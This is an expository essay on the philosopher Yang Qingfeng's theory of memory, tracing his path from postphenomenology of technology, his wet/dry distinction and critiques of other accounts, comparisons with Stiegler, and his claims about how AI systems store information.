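# Yang Qingfeng's philosophy of memory and technology

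## Who is Yang Qingfeng, and how did he come to study memory?

Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰, born 1974) is a Chinese philosopher of technology and a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. He argues that memory is part of what makes up a person's life, expresses their vitality and lets them recognise themselves as the same person over time. In his view, philosophers have wrongly treated memory as an attachment to perception and knowledge, a store for what someone has already seen or learned.

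Yang (2026), in *Memory Enhancement, Memory and States of Life*, gives a practical reason for reopening the question. Scientists now use drugs, brain-computer interfaces (devices that link a brain to a machine) and, in laboratory animals, optogenetics (which controls chosen brain cells with light) to strengthen memory, alter its content or steer the act of remembering. Yang thinks these scientists cannot say what they are changing as long as they keep the inherited view of memory.

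Yang taught at Shanghai University until at least 2017 and at one time chaired its philosophy department. According to Fudan University's *Qingfeng Yang* (2026), he also visited Dartmouth College in the United States in 2012–13 and Swinburne University of Technology in Australia in 2017. By 2020 he was publishing from Fudan's Centre for Biomedical Ethics, and he now works at its Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future. *Augmented Intelligence* (Yang, 2023) lists the Shanghai AI Laboratory as a second affiliation alongside Fudan. He now writes about brain implants and machine memory, and has held posts close to both medicine and AI research, but he came from a different background and taught himself the technical literature.

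### Technology, space and images

Yang came to the study of memory late. Fudan University lists five books by him, and the first three are on the phenomenology of technology: an introduction to the field (2005), a study of the experience of spatial closeness under modern technology (2011), and *Flying Albatross* (2015), on the American philosopher Don Ihde.

Phenomenology is the philosophical tradition that describes how things appear in experience. It took shape in the early twentieth century in the writings of Edmund Husserl. Ihde counted Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Jean-Paul Sartre and Paul Ricoeur among those who later modified it, according to Peking University's *美国现象学技术哲学家伊德在北大举办系列讲座* (2006), the announcement of a lecture series in Beijing. A phenomenologist studying the telephone, on which Yang published an article in 2009, asks what it is like to hear a voice at one's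 ear while the speaker is in another city, and whether that person then counts as near or far, rather than how the signal travels.

Ihde wanted to bring this kind of description closer to science and engineering. In his preface to Yang's *翱翔的信天翁* (2015), the Chinese original of *Flying Albatross*, he explains the albatross in the title. In Coleridge's *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, a sailor who has shot an albatross must wear its corpse around his neck. Ihde felt that he had carried a similar weight for thirty years, the belief that phenomenology is subjectivist and hostile to science. Yang's title instead shows the albatross in flight.

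To get rid of the weight, Ihde revised the method and named the result postphenomenology. Its practitioners do case studies of particular technologies. They study the relation between the human subject and the object, including the roles of the human body and the device's material, instead of treating subject and object as separate things. Husserl had looked for essences, the features without which a thing would not be what it is. Ihde reported finding "multistabilities", several stable ways in which one thing can appear. For example, the same line drawing can look like a cube seen from above or from below, and neither view is the correct one.

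In his preface, Ihde called Yang's book the first from China to treat his work systematically and as a whole. He mildly disagreed with Yang, who had traced Ihde's whole development to his early writing on sound and listening. Ihde accepted that *Listening and Voice* (1976) was his first original work in phenomenology, but he pointed out that the same years had been "more widely productive" and had also yielded *Experimental Phenomenology* (1977) and *Technics and Praxis* (1979). Ihde was a friendly reader of a book about himself, but his preface is still good evidence of how closely Yang had studied one thinker before he turned to memory.

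Yang also worked on images during these years. He published articles on picture-consciousness in 2011 and 2013, and held two grants on imaging technology and experience from 2013 to 2017.

### The turn to memory

The word "memory" first appears in Yang's listed titles in 2011, in a piece on modernism, technology and urban memory for a volume on Shanghai after its World Exposition. That is the only one of the sixteen articles Fudan University lists from before 2015 with the word in its title, compared with twelve of the twenty-four from 2015 to 2022. The first of those twelve are a newspaper article on memory in digital form (2015), an article on urban space and "memory of subject" (2016) and one on the digitalization of history, cognition and memory (2017). Fudan gives only the titles of these four works, which are enough to date his interest in memory and identify its first subjects, cities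 and digital records, but not to attribute any particular argument to him.

Yang's argument can first be seen in the abstract of his September 2017 article, *Memory Studies in Modern Philosophy* (Yang, 2017), where he complained that philosophers had let the study of memory stagnate while historians, psychologists and neuroscientists made progress. By then he was writing about memory in general.

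Yang took up AI in the same year. He told Zhou (2025), in *Bridging Minds and Machines*, that he had "stepped into the realm of philosophy of AI in 2017", at about the time AI became a national strategy in China. He described his route as accidental. He said he began with classical philosophical texts, used popular science writing to learn his way around the technical fields, and then went back to the original papers. He was recalling this eight years later, but Fudan's list of his publications is consistent with it. The first title to combine memory and AI, *Philosophy of Memory: A Key to encode AI*, dates from 2018, and several more followed before the book *Memory Studies and Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. The list gives only titles for all of these, too.

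Given these dates, AI cannot have first led him to study memory, which had been in his titles since 2011. It seems more likely that he came to memory through his older interests in space, images and digital records, and that AI then gave him a new field in which to study it. A 2018 title, *From Perception to Memory: the change of film image under new technology*, also suggests this, though a title is not conclusive evidence.

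From 2020 Yang's work branched into several topics. According to its abstract, *Psychologism in Memory Studies and Its Beyond* (Yang 2020) criticizes the habit of starting every question about memory from psychology. In the same year he published on an ethics of forgetting, in connection with the health codes that people in China showed on their phones during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2021 on human enhancement and what he called the "drug of memory". For these two works, the only source used here is their titles in the list of his publications. His 2022 article on memory enhancement found, by his own summary in 2026, that enhancing memory leads to a new, incomplete form of autonomy. A major state grant for 2020–2025, on human enhancement from a humanist perspective, helps explain why he concentrated on this topic, and he acknowledges it in articles of 2023, 2024 and 2026.

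Yang's most recent work takes up particular technologies. Yang (2024) examined digital resurrection, the use of data and AI to produce a talking or moving likeness of a dead person. Yang (2025), in *Brain Computer Interfaces, Memory Enhancement, and Incomplete Identity*, considered how people identify with a body that is partly a machine. The English abstracts of both papers outline their arguments. In the 2026 article, Yang argues for his general theory at length. He starts from three "states of life" (ordinary, ill and enhanced), which he had distinguished in a 2022 article, and asks what memory is like for a creature that passes through them. He has also begun to write about superintelligence, in Yang (2025), *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*.

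Ihde's influence is easiest to see in a smaller piece from this period. *Letters, Enhanced Reading and the Presence of Proche* (Yang, 2024) discusses historical letters that are badly damaged or still sealed, but can now be read using X-ray microtomography, which scans an object in fine slices. According to the abstract, Yang holds that seeing such a letter on a screen is technological rather than natural, and that it changes the content that appears and presents the absent writer in a new way. One of Ihde's Beijing lectures in 2006 had also dealt with imaging technologies that make the invisible visible. Yang keeps Ihde's question about the instrument and adds the letter's role as a form of cultural memory.

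Ihde's influence is harder to find in Yang's larger theory. Yang's articles on digital resurrection and on states of life both cite Husserl and Ricoeur, but neither cites anything by Ihde. Yang also differs from Ihde on method. He begins, as Ihde would, with what scientists are actually doing to memory, but he does so to reach what he calls its a priori essence, and Ihde had given up looking for essences. Anyone who thinks that memory might be multistable, one thing in a neuroscience laboratory and another at a graveside, could use the subject of Yang's 2015 book to argue against him.

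### Retention and recollection

Yang draws on Husserl for the theory of memory, particularly his distinction between two ways of having the past in mind. This distinction is usually illustrated with a melody.

When someone listening to a tune hears the third note, they are still aware of the second as *just past* and of the first as a little further past. Husserl calls this primary retention. Without it, the listener would hear isolated sounds instead of a tune. If the second note were still present in the same way as the third, the listener would hear a chord. Primary retention is effortless and involuntary, and it is part of hearing a melody at all.

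If the same person replays the tune in their head the next day, they are engaged in recollection, or secondary retention. They have to bring the tune back, and may start in the middle, forget what comes next or get a note wrong. During the replay, each imagined note is in turn retained as "just past", so recollection reproduces the whole experience of hearing the tune unfold, including retention. The person is aware that what they are recollecting is not happening now.

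Yang sharpens this contrast by reading Husserl's image of retention as a comet's tail to mean that what is retained is a mere afterimage. On his reading, only recollection has intentionality, meaning that it is directed at an object, and retention does not. This matters to him because one version of the attachment view says that memory is simply the retention of perception, which would make memory dependent on perception. Recollection gives memory a claim to independence because it is an act with its own object.

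This reading is open to challenge. In his lectures on time-consciousness, Husserl describes retention as a peculiar kind of intentionality, directed at the note that has just gone without deliberately recalling it. If Husserl is right, every perception that lasts longer than an instant already involves some grasp of the past, and perception may depend on memory rather than the reverse, as Yang fears. That would support Yang's general case, but it would also mean that he cannot base the independence of memory on recollection alone. Yang is also wary of Husserl because he finds his distinction between memory and perception ambiguous, since Husserl treats remembering as a modified and far less self-evident form of perceiving.

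### Facts, events and skills

Psychologists divide memory differently, by what a person retains. Yang works with three kinds, which he credits to the Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving.

Semantic memory is memory for facts. Lai and Chen (2026), in *Aphantasia and Imageless Episodic Memory*, give the example of remembering that Kafka died in 1924, which someone can do without knowing when or where they learned it. Episodic memory is memory for events a person has lived through, including where and when they happened and how they felt. An example is remembering a trip from one's youth, who came along and how exciting it was. Procedural memory is memory for skills, such as riding a bicycle. Psychologists classify the first two as explicit memory and the third as implicit, because a cyclist can stay upright without bringing anything to mind.

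This division doesn't match Husserl's. With the melody, knowing who composed it is semantic memory, remembering last night's concert is episodic, and knowing how to play it is procedural. Husserl's recollection is closest to episodic memory, but primary retention fits none of the three because it is a feature of listening.

Yang uses this division in several places. He observes that in ordinary ageing, people forget names and mislay their glasses but keep the skills they learned as children, which only become slower. He also thinks that anyone who proposes to alter a memory must first decide which kind they mean. In 2025 he told Zhou that AI handled semantic memory well but had difficulty with the other two kinds.

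It is still unsettled how the psychologists' categories relate to experience, as Lai and Chen show in the same special issue as Yang. They discuss aphantasia, which is an inability to form mental images at will, or great difficulty in doing so. In one experiment they report, 40 people with aphantasia and 80 without it watched a film of a staged crime and described it two days later. The people with aphantasia correctly recalled about 30 of 71 possible details on average and the others about 38, but the two groups were equally accurate in what they reported. Lai and Chen conclude that a person can have episodic memory without any inner replay, provided they can store and retrieve what happened, when and where. A phenomenologist who starts from the feeling of the past returning will find that definition incomplete, since it would cover someone who remembers without any mental images.

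## What does he think other accounts of memory get wrong, and what does he propose instead?

Yang criticized other accounts of memory in articles from 2017 and 2020, and proposed an alternative in 2026. This section is based on the abstracts of the two earlier articles and the full text of the 2026 work.

### The complaint against philosophers

Yang wrote in 2017 that "the fire of memory goes out in the stove of philosophy." He thought philosophers were still reflecting and describing as Henri Bergson and Husserl had done more than a century earlier. Other disciplines had produced concepts such as collective memory and cross-cultural memory, but in his view philosophers had added nothing useful beyond a list of memory types. They also weren't leading any practical work, such as commemorations or experiments. Yang blamed philosophy's long pursuit of knowledge and truth for making philosophers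 forget about memory. He wanted them to go back to memory as people experience it and ask what that experience consists of.

This description was already out of date for philosophy in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), published five months before Yang's article, described the philosophy of memory as a distinct field. It traced the field's growth to the late 1990s, when philosophers began to draw on psychology and the other sciences of memory. In *The Philosophy of Memory Today and Tomorrow* (2018), Michaelian, Debus and Perrin reported a stable consensus that empirical research helps to settle philosophical debates about memory. Their contributors wrote about painful memories, remembering in groups and whether people are to blame for forgetting. In one chapter, Craver and Rosenbaum asked whether people with amnesia can consent to take part in experiments,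 and argued that consent can still hold after a person has forgotten giving it.

Still, Yang had a point about the neglect, though it seems to have been ending when he described it. In the book review *M. Rowlands, Memory and the self*, Trakas (2018) also thought that philosophers of mind had paid memory little attention, and Michaelian and colleagues were surprised that the field had emerged so late. The University of Grenoble's research centre on the subject dates only from 2018, according to Michaelian and Perrin in *The Centre for Philosophy of Memory*.

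### Psychology as the starting point

In 2020 Yang criticized the habit of starting accounts of memory from psychology, which he called "psychologism." He borrowed the word from Husserl, who began his work on logic by attacking the attempt to base the laws of logic on facts about how people think.

He considered two solutions and found both defective. Natural scientists reduce psychological phenomena to biological and physical ones and settle questions by experiment. Yang thought this might lead back to the limitations of logical positivism, the early twentieth-century doctrine that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation can test it. Phenomenologists criticize psychology from their own standpoint but easily overlook new developments in science. Yang concluded that experimental psychologists had moved away from what memory originally is, and that researchers should return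 to "memory itself" and treat it as a central feature of human existence.

It is hard to see how anyone could reach memory itself without taking one of these routes, and Yang's later work still depends on psychology. In 2026 he uses Tulving's categories of semantic, episodic and procedural memory to explain his own. He objects that the standard classifications ignore memory during sleep and in illness. This may be true of the classifications, but psychologists do study both. *Rapid memory consolidation* (Zhou, Tian and Jiang, 2024), for example, discusses how sleep helps new memories last.

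### The attachment view

Yang mainly criticizes what he calls the attachment view of memory. Since 2018, he has distinguished three forms of it, which treat memory as a source of knowledge, a low stage of cognition, or a residue of perception. In the first form, the memory of a journey is valuable only as evidence of where someone went. In the second, remembering ranks below reasoning and supplies it with raw material. In the third, remembering a face is simply retaining some of what one once saw. Yang thinks the attachment view explains why scientists classify memory enhancement as a kind of cognitive enhancement.

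These three claims are independent, and not all of them make memory subordinate. Perception is also a source of knowledge, but nobody concludes from this that it is a mere attachment to something else. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* calls memory a set of "cognitive capacities" but also separates it from perception, because people remember things that are no longer happening. So a philosopher can classify memory as cognitive without making it a leftover of perception.

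Yang is right that the emphasis on knowledge persists. Wang and Michaelian published *The Generationist Turn in the Epistemology of Memory* (2026) alongside Yang's article in a special issue of the Chinese *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*. They hold that memory matters in the philosophy of mind largely because it is a core source of knowledge. But they also complain that most recent philosophers of memory have neglected questions about knowledge in favour of questions about the mind. If they are right, the preoccupation with knowledge that Yang blames is weaker among specialists than he suggests.

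### Six conceptions of memory

In the 2026 article, Yang sorts the philosophical tradition into six conceptions of memory and adopts the last, memory as an expression of life.

The oldest account he criticizes treats memory as a trace. Yang takes it from Plato's comparison of the soul to a block of wax, which he reads through Ricoeur. According to Yang, Ricoeur summed up Plato's view as the present representation of an absent thing, and distinguished imprints on the soul, on the body and on other materials. Yang connects the bodily imprint with the memory traces that neuroscientists now look for in brain cells. He objects to the theory because he finds it puzzling that a trace begins as something foreign to the soul and then becomes part of its contents. The theory also leaves out time. A scratch on a table, for example, exists entirely in the present, and nothing about it makes it a memory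 of a past event.

Other philosophers put time at the centre of memory and treat memory as a representation of the past. Yang cites Aristotle, who said that memory is of the past, and Bertrand Russell, who treated it as knowledge of the past. Russell held that remembering happens now although its object is past. Yang thinks this made memory an odd hybrid of present and past, and so encouraged the modern attachment view. The objection seems too harsh, since looking at a photograph from 1950 is also a present act with a past object. Yang prefers Ricoeur's reading of Aristotle, in which recollection goes back across the time between an original impression and its return. On this reading, time connects passive memory with active recollection.

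Husserl treats memory as an act of consciousness, and Yang objects that he left the line between remembering and perceiving unclear. Yang groups this view with a scientific theory from a 2017 article by Richards, who held that memory exists to help people make good decisions. Forgetting, which would be a failure if memory existed to bring back the past, is useful on Richards's theory because it clears out stale information and stops people from relying too heavily on the details of one past event.

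Another view is that memory is a capacity of the soul, usually the power to keep what we have perceived. Yang replies that keeping things is a function of memory and not its basic character, since he thinks only recollection is directed at an object. He finds a more active version of this view in the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who holds that people have a past *because* they can make a completed process of consciousness present again.

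The fifth conception treats remembering as an ethical practice, something people ought to do. Yang names no single defender and identifies no clear flaw in it, so it is unclear how far he accepts the reasoning behind it. That reasoning starts from Aristotle's description of recollection as inference and search. Yang says that analyzing recollection reveals the inference and the search but no act of remembering. He adds that physicists now regard the passage of time as an illusion, so there is no stored past to find. This leaves remembering with a mainly ethical meaning.

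Neither step is convincing. A walk is still a walk even though it consists of steps. Physicists who deny that time passes usually hold that past events are as real as present ones, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument requires. The ethical conclusion also faces a difficulty, because a duty to remember the victims of a massacre depends on the massacre having happened.

Yang combines Aristotle with Thomas Aquinas to explain memory as an expression of life. Aristotle analyzed waking and sleeping as attributes of living things but did not explain memory in terms of them. Aquinas counted memory among the powers of the soul but overlooked its connection with life. Yang concludes that memory is a power of life itself and that different conditions of life bring different kinds of memory. Theories of memory as a trace, an act or a capacity each describe one part of this. Yang thinks happy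 and painful memories together give a life its meaning, but he does not think memory is always good for the person who has it. He credits Ricoeur with showing that remembering and forgetting can also conceal life.

### Wet and dry memory

Yang also takes the terms for his own classification from Aristotle. In the passage Yang uses, Aristotle says that every living body has hot, cold, dry and moist qualities, and he associates life with heat and moisture and death with cold and dryness. A living branch, for instance, is full of water and dries out when it dies.

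Wet memory, by analogy, is fresh experience. It is rich and vivid, but wet memories interfere with one another and are easily lost. With time the experience weakens, and the person encodes, sorts and stores it. It then becomes dry memory, which is no longer fresh but is orderly and easy to retrieve.

Yang distinguishes wet from dry memory by content as well as by age. Wet memory is episodic and full of personal detail, while dry memory is semantic or procedural and evokes little feeling. The same memory is often wet by one criterion and dry by the other.

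| | Acquired a moment ago | Acquired thirty years ago |
|---|---|---|
| An event lived through | A quarrel that has just ended: wet by age, wet by content | A wedding: dry by age, wet by content |
| A fact | A phone number just heard: wet by age, dry by content | The capital of Hungary, learned at school: dry by age, dry by content |

Psychologists avoid this problem by classifying memories separately by duration and by content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Atkinson and Shiffrin sorted memories in 1968 by how long they last, with short-term memory holding information for up to thirty seconds. The division into semantic and episodic memory concerns content. Yang is inconsistent about working memory, the small number of items that someone can hold in mind and manipulate. He leaves it out of his scheme because, he says, it is defined by duration, whereas wet and dry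 are about content. Yet he has already matched wet memory with short-term memory, which is also defined by duration and which, according to the encyclopedia, is roughly the same thing as working memory.

Vividness doesn't reliably go with episodic content either. Lai and Chen report an experiment by Siena and Simons in which 20 people with aphantasia and 27 without it studied coloured objects, then adjusted each object's colour on a screen to match their memory. Those with aphantasia rated their memories as much less vivid, but they recalled the colours just as successfully and precisely. If Lai and Chen are right to count this as episodic memory, it is "wet" in content but not vivid. Age and orderliness are also only loosely linked. Psychologists usually think that memories take years to consolidate, but Zhou and colleagues describe evidence that new information can consolidate quickly when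 it fits what a person already knows. A chess player who hears about a new variation in a familiar opening may have an orderly, "dry" memory of it by the evening.

Yang could answer that wet and dry are the two ends of a scale. A couple's memory of their wedding dries out as they retell it, until they remember the anecdote better than the day, though an old song may bring some of the day back. I think this is the most promising way to read the distinction.

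But Yang would then have to say what the scale measures. If it measures vividness, then memories are often wet because they are recent or episodic, but neither property defines wetness.

Yang asks why memory should be called wet or dry when neuroscientists call cognition hot or cold. The Cambridge neuroscientist Barbara Sahakian uses "cold" for abstract abilities such as mental flexibility and self-control, and "hot" for thinking that depends on emotion and reward. Yang objects that "hot cognition" confuses emotion with cognition, and he reserves wet and dry for memory because memory belongs to life. But Aristotle, to whom Yang appeals, linked life with heat as well as moisture, so Aristotle's scheme gives no reason to assign one pair of qualities to cognition and the other to life.

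The wet-dry division also seems unlikely to defeat the attachment view. Wet memory is fresh experience that fades until the person encodes and stores it, which sounds much like memory as a residue of perception. Yang could reply that a memory's origin doesn't determine its purpose. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on his claims about memory and life, and the division adds little to it.

### Does memory enhancement include cognitive enhancement?

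Yang wants to reverse the usual classification and treat cognitive enhancement as part of memory enhancement, because he thinks cognition helps to form memories. In his example, the letters *aabcsrtt* are hard to remember, but they become easier for someone who notices that they are a scrambled form of "abstract".

The premise is plausible, and the findings on rapid consolidation support it, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Sleep also helps people form memories, but it isn't part of memory. A drug that improved only self-control would enhance cognition, on Sahakian's list, without enhancing anyone's memory. The example also helps Yang's opponents somewhat, because it shows that memory depends on cognition. He could reply that nobody can unscramble the letters without remembering the word "abstract", so cognition depends on memory too. Together these points show that memory and cognition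 depend on each other, which is a good reason not to classify either one under the other.

Yang concedes part of this, writing that his theory deals fairly well with the cognitive basis of memory but that much of what it says about memory's basis in life is open to dispute. He also says that the meaning of the link between memory and life needs further interpretation, and he claims only that the wet-dry division offers hope of overcoming the attachment view.

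### Rival theories in the same special issue

The other contributors to the 2026 special issue ask questions that Yang mostly passes over. One is how remembering something differs from merely seeming to remember it. Yu (2026), in *Multisensory Memory and Its Challenges and Revision to Mnemonic Causal Theory*, starts from the answer C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave in 1966. They held that a person remembers an event only if their present account of it is roughly accurate and their original experience helped cause that account through a memory trace whose structure resembles the experience.

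Martin and Deutscher illustrated this with a man called Kent, who sees a car accident and then forgets it after a second accident. A hypnotist who knows nothing about the first accident happens to suggest the same details to him, and Kent then describes that accident correctly. He is not remembering, because his description comes from the hypnotist. Martin and Deutscher also imagined a student who burns a chemical formula into his palm with a hot needle and reads it by touch in an exam. An unbroken chain connects the textbook to his answer, but he remembers the marks and not the formula.

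Yu thinks this theory is too simple for memories that combine several senses, because people reconstruct such memories and can easily add to them. He cites an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, who gave participants descriptions of three real events from their childhood and an invented one, in which they got lost in a shopping mall at the age of five. At first 29% recalled the invented event at least partly, and 25% still did later. Yu proposes replacing the single causal chain with a network. The brain predicts what it should be sensing or recalling, compares the predictions across the senses and corrects the errors, so that past experience still constrains what it reconstructs. It is not clear that this solves the problem, since the same process evidently failed to correct the false memories in Loftus's experiment.

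Cases like these are awkward for Yang because the wet-dry division doesn't explain what is wrong with a false memory. A false memory of being lost as a child can be vivid, personal and important to someone's sense of who they are, so it has the marks of wet memory. Yang needs some account of truth, because he says that memory lets people recognise themselves, and people can be mistaken about their own past. He could accept a causal condition without giving up much, since Martin and Deutscher set out what must be true for someone to remember, and he could add an account of why remembering matters.

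Wang and Michaelian ask whether memory can give people new reasons for belief or only preserve old ones. Preservationists hold that a justified belief in memory must have got its justification earlier, from perception, testimony or some other source. Generationists hold that memory can itself produce justification. Wang and Michaelian illustrate one of their arguments with two characters, Changsheng and Qingfeng, who share names with two of the issue's contributors. Changsheng is too absorbed in giving a talk to form the belief that Qingfeng is in the audience. That evening his wife asks who was there, he thinks back, and he believes for the first time that Qingfeng was present.

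Kengo Miyazono and Uku Tooming object that Changsheng already had good reason for the belief when he saw Qingfeng, so perception justified it. They think memory does provide the justification in a different case. Naomi remembers scoring a goal as a child. She fell after her shot and lost sight of the ball, but in her memory she sees its whole flight. Her memory system has filled the gap using the principle that objects move along continuous paths. If only memory can use that principle in this way, and doing so usually gives accurate results, then memory, rather than what she saw, justifies her belief about the flight.

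Generationism supports Yang's argument more than he seems to have noticed. If memory can justify beliefs that perception could not, it is more than a residue of perception, and one form of the attachment view fails by the epistemologists' own standards. Wang and Michaelian report that generationism is now the dominant position and that preservationists have offered few recent defences. Michaelian and colleagues had already found wide agreement in 2018 that remembering is active and reconstructive. Yang similarly rejects the picture of memories as things in a drawer waiting to be taken out, but his article cites none of this work.

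He could still reply that generationists value memory for the knowledge it provides, and so keep the first form of the attachment view. A widow thinking about her wedding is not usually trying to prove that it happened. A theory that covers only her evidence for the wedding leaves out most of what the memory means to her, which is what Yang wants to explain.

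## How do technical records and AI enter his account of memory?

The widow probably has photographs of her wedding, and perhaps a video. These may only help her remember, or they may be part of the remembering itself. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) argued that such records are part of remembering, which makes him an obvious source for a philosopher of memory and technology. Yang has published on digital memory since 2015, but his 2026 article shows no clear influence from Stiegler.

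### Stiegler's recorded melody

According to Li's *Cinema and Industrialization of Memory* (2017), Stiegler studied philosophy in prison while serving five years for armed robbery, and later wrote his doctorate under Jacques Derrida. Stiegler started with Husserl's two forms of memory, the primary retention involved in hearing a melody and the later recollection of it. He added *tertiary retention*, which is memory held in technical objects such as writing, photographs and databases.

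Ruiz (2024), in *Memoria y tecnología en la filosofía de Bernard Stiegler*, explains that for Stiegler this kind of memory began with stone tools. Genes carry what a species has inherited, and a nervous system holds what one animal has learned, but that learning dies with the animal. The shape of a worked flint preserves the toolmaker's gesture. Someone born a century later can learn from it, so for the first time one individual's learning could pass to others by non-biological means.

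Stiegler held that objects that store information also shape recollection and even perception, and his best-known argument for this concerns a recorded melody. When someone plays an unfamiliar record twice, the sound is the same but the experience differs. On the second hearing, the listener waits for the change of key that surprised them earlier and notices a bass line they had missed. The record hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the listener, who now remembers the first hearing. That memory affects which notes stand out and what the listener holds on to as the tune goes by. Husserl called this holding on "primary retention" and treated it as part of perception, separate from recollection. If Stiegler is right, recollection operates within perception by selecting what the listener retains.

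The record matters because it allows exact repetition. Before the phonograph, a singer who repeated a song might have sung it a little differently each time.

This is a good argument that memory shapes perception, but it proves less about recordings, because the effect doesn't depend on them. Someone who hears a street musician play a tune twice will also hear it differently the second time. A recording makes the effect easy to demonstrate because it rules out a change in the sound.

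Meng (2024) explains in *The Phenomenological Origin of Tertiary Retention* that Stiegler differed from Husserl in holding that tertiary retention is constitutive, so that technology helps to make human existence what it is. Meng traces the idea to "The Origin of Geometry", a late text in which Husserl turned from the individual subject to history and tradition. Geometry is a better example than the melody because nobody could remember two thousand years of proofs, and most of the later ones would never have existed without written records.

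Personal memory lies somewhere between the two. In *AI and memory*, Hoskins (2024) mentions experiments with SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck that takes a picture whenever it moves, or every 30 seconds. Martin Conway and two colleagues used it to try to help Claire, a woman with amnesia, remember. If someone can recall an afternoon only with such pictures, it is reasonable to call the pictures part of her remembering. For most people, a photograph of an afternoon they remember anyway contributes much less to remembering it.

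### Memory as an industry

Stiegler worried about who produces these records. A film, like a melody, exists only as it unfolds in time, and Li explains that for Stiegler its flow runs together with the viewer's stream of consciousness. A film carries the viewer along, while a novel needs an attentive reader to turn the pages. Companies can also edit, store and exchange recordings, and therefore sell them. Stiegler thought the culture industries had created a "market of consciousness", in which people's time and attention become goods, and he faulted Marx for not considering this kind of capital.

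He feared that the industry would synchronize viewers' inner time with its products and let technicians adjust how viewers experience beauty. He called the result "symbolic misery". The melody argument shows why this might happen. If what people remember affects what they notice, a company that supplies many of their memories gains some influence over their perception.

But the same argument gives a reason to doubt that everyone will end up alike. Two people who watch the same film bring different memories to it, so they should notice different things.

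Stiegler thought technology could both help and harm, so he described it with the Greek word *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison. He regarded cinema as an art that could resist the industry. Ruiz adds that Stiegler saw digital media as different from film and radio because people who receive material can also send it. They still lose something by handing memory over to devices. For example, someone who loses a phone may find that they no longer know any of their friends' numbers.

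### How much does Yang take from Stiegler?

Yang's 2026 article, which doesn't cite Stiegler, brings external records into its theory mainly through Ricoeur's mention of imprints on material carriers. Yang says this mention lays a good foundation for discussing both "data memory" and neuroscience, but he develops only the neuroscience.

Yang comes closest to Stiegler in his discussion of the film *Criminal* (2016), in which the CIA has a dead agent's memories implanted in a violent convict. He compares the growth of these memories to a chick hatching from an egg, and counts photographs among the outside things that help them grow. A picture of the agent's wife by the sea gradually draws the convict towards love. Here a record helps to form a memory instead of just storing it. But Yang uses the story to show that memory involves emotion and identity, and does not develop a theory of photographs.

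The abstracts of Yang's earlier articles don't suggest that Stiegler influenced him more than this. The 2017 abstract names Bergson and Husserl, and the 2020 abstract starts from Husserl's attack on psychologism. This is weak evidence, since an abstract rarely names everyone an author has used. Yang could have read Stiegler. A Chinese translation of Stiegler's book on cinema came out in 2012, and Li's article appeared in Shanghai University's own journal in September 2017, when Yang was teaching there. Still, there is little evidence that Stiegler shaped Yang's theory.

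If Yang did engage closely with Stiegler, he most likely did so in his work on digital records and intelligent machines. Besides his articles from 2015 to 2018 on digital memory, digitalized history and AI, Fudan University's list includes *Data Experience as a New Form of Human Experience*, *Labour, Memory and intelligent Machine* and the book *Memory Studies and Artificial Intelligence*, all from 2020. The list gives only titles, so it's unclear whether Yang thinks a database can remember. Fudan's profile mentions the book first among his works but doesn't describe its argument or reception. In 2026, Yang refers readers to three of his articles from 2018 and 2022 but doesn't cite the book.

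The two philosophers differ most over how memory relates to life. Ruiz explains that Stiegler regarded a technical object as lifeless matter that people have organized and that still carries memory, whereas Yang calls memory a power of life itself. This difference matters for Yang's category of dry memory, because "encoded, sorted, stored and easy to retrieve" describes a database at least as well as a person. Yang doesn't say whether a dry memory can exist outside a living body. If it can, some memory doesn't need life. If it can't, the widow's wedding video isn't memory, and he needs another way to explain why losing it would be so painful.

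Stiegler's example of the recorded melody could also have helped Yang argue against the attachment view, because it shows that perception depends on memory. But to use it, Yang would have to give up his view that primary retention is a mere afterimage, since Stiegler holds that primary retention is selective.

### What Yang says about AI memory

In his 2025 interview with Zhou, Yang said people used to compare memory to words carved in stone, which slowly wear away. He preferred to describe memory as "an ongoing process of selective reconstruction". Memories with strong emotions tend to last longer, and the past becomes a "curated treasure" that guides what a person finds relevant now. This view resembles Stiegler's claim about selection, but Yang credited it to modern research.

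Yang said that AI cannot yet achieve long-term memory, because large language models cannot easily retain every conversation with people. He also said that AI handles semantic memory well but has difficulty with procedural and episodic memory.

These claims conflict. A model that can give the year of Kafka's death months after its training has kept that fact for a long time. Yang probably meant the narrower complaint that models don't build up lasting memories from their own conversations. His standard is also odd, because people don't remember every conversation either, and if memory is selective, as he says, they shouldn't be expected to.

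### Where AI systems keep information

Testing the claims is easier if we distinguish two places where an AI system can keep information. *Human-inspired Perspectives* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls them parametric and non-parametric memory.

Parametric memory is stored in a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. What the model has learned about Kafka is spread over many parameters, so nobody can look up his date of death in one particular place. In ordinary use, conversations don't change the parameters. Developers can train the model further, but this may damage what it learned before. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Memory Intelligence*, list this "catastrophic forgetting" among the inherent drawbacks of large models.

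Non-parametric memory is stored outside the model, for example in a database. Software saves a conversation or a summary of it. When the user later asks a new question, the software searches the saved text for related passages and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer as though it had kept the conversation. The survey *Rethinking Memory in AI* lists six operations on AI memory, including updating, retrieval and forgetting, so developers do more than store transcripts.

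By late 2026, AI assistants and agents commonly combine the two. Yang's first claim therefore holds for the fixed parameters of a model in ordinary use, but not for the system as a whole. The claim was already out of date in 2025. Hoskins describes a memory feature that OpenAI began rolling out in ChatGPT in early 2024, more than a year before the interview. Users could tell the chatbot to remember something about them, and it could also pick up details as they talked.

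Searching an external store fits part of Yang's account. The software uses the present question to select a few relevant passages from perhaps thousands. But it usually selects them by similarity of meaning or wording, not by how much an event mattered to anyone.

### Facts, skills and events

Yang is broadly right that language models handle factual knowledge well, though they also make confident errors. His view of procedural memory is harder to defend. He and his colleagues describe systems that hold skills as rules or code, or acquire them through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A language model's ability to translate a sentence or write a program is also closer to a skill than to a list of facts. Yang may have had bodily skills in mind, such as riding a bicycle. A chatbot has no such skills because it has no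 body, but a robot's control program can store a learned movement in its parameters, just as a language model stores vocabulary.

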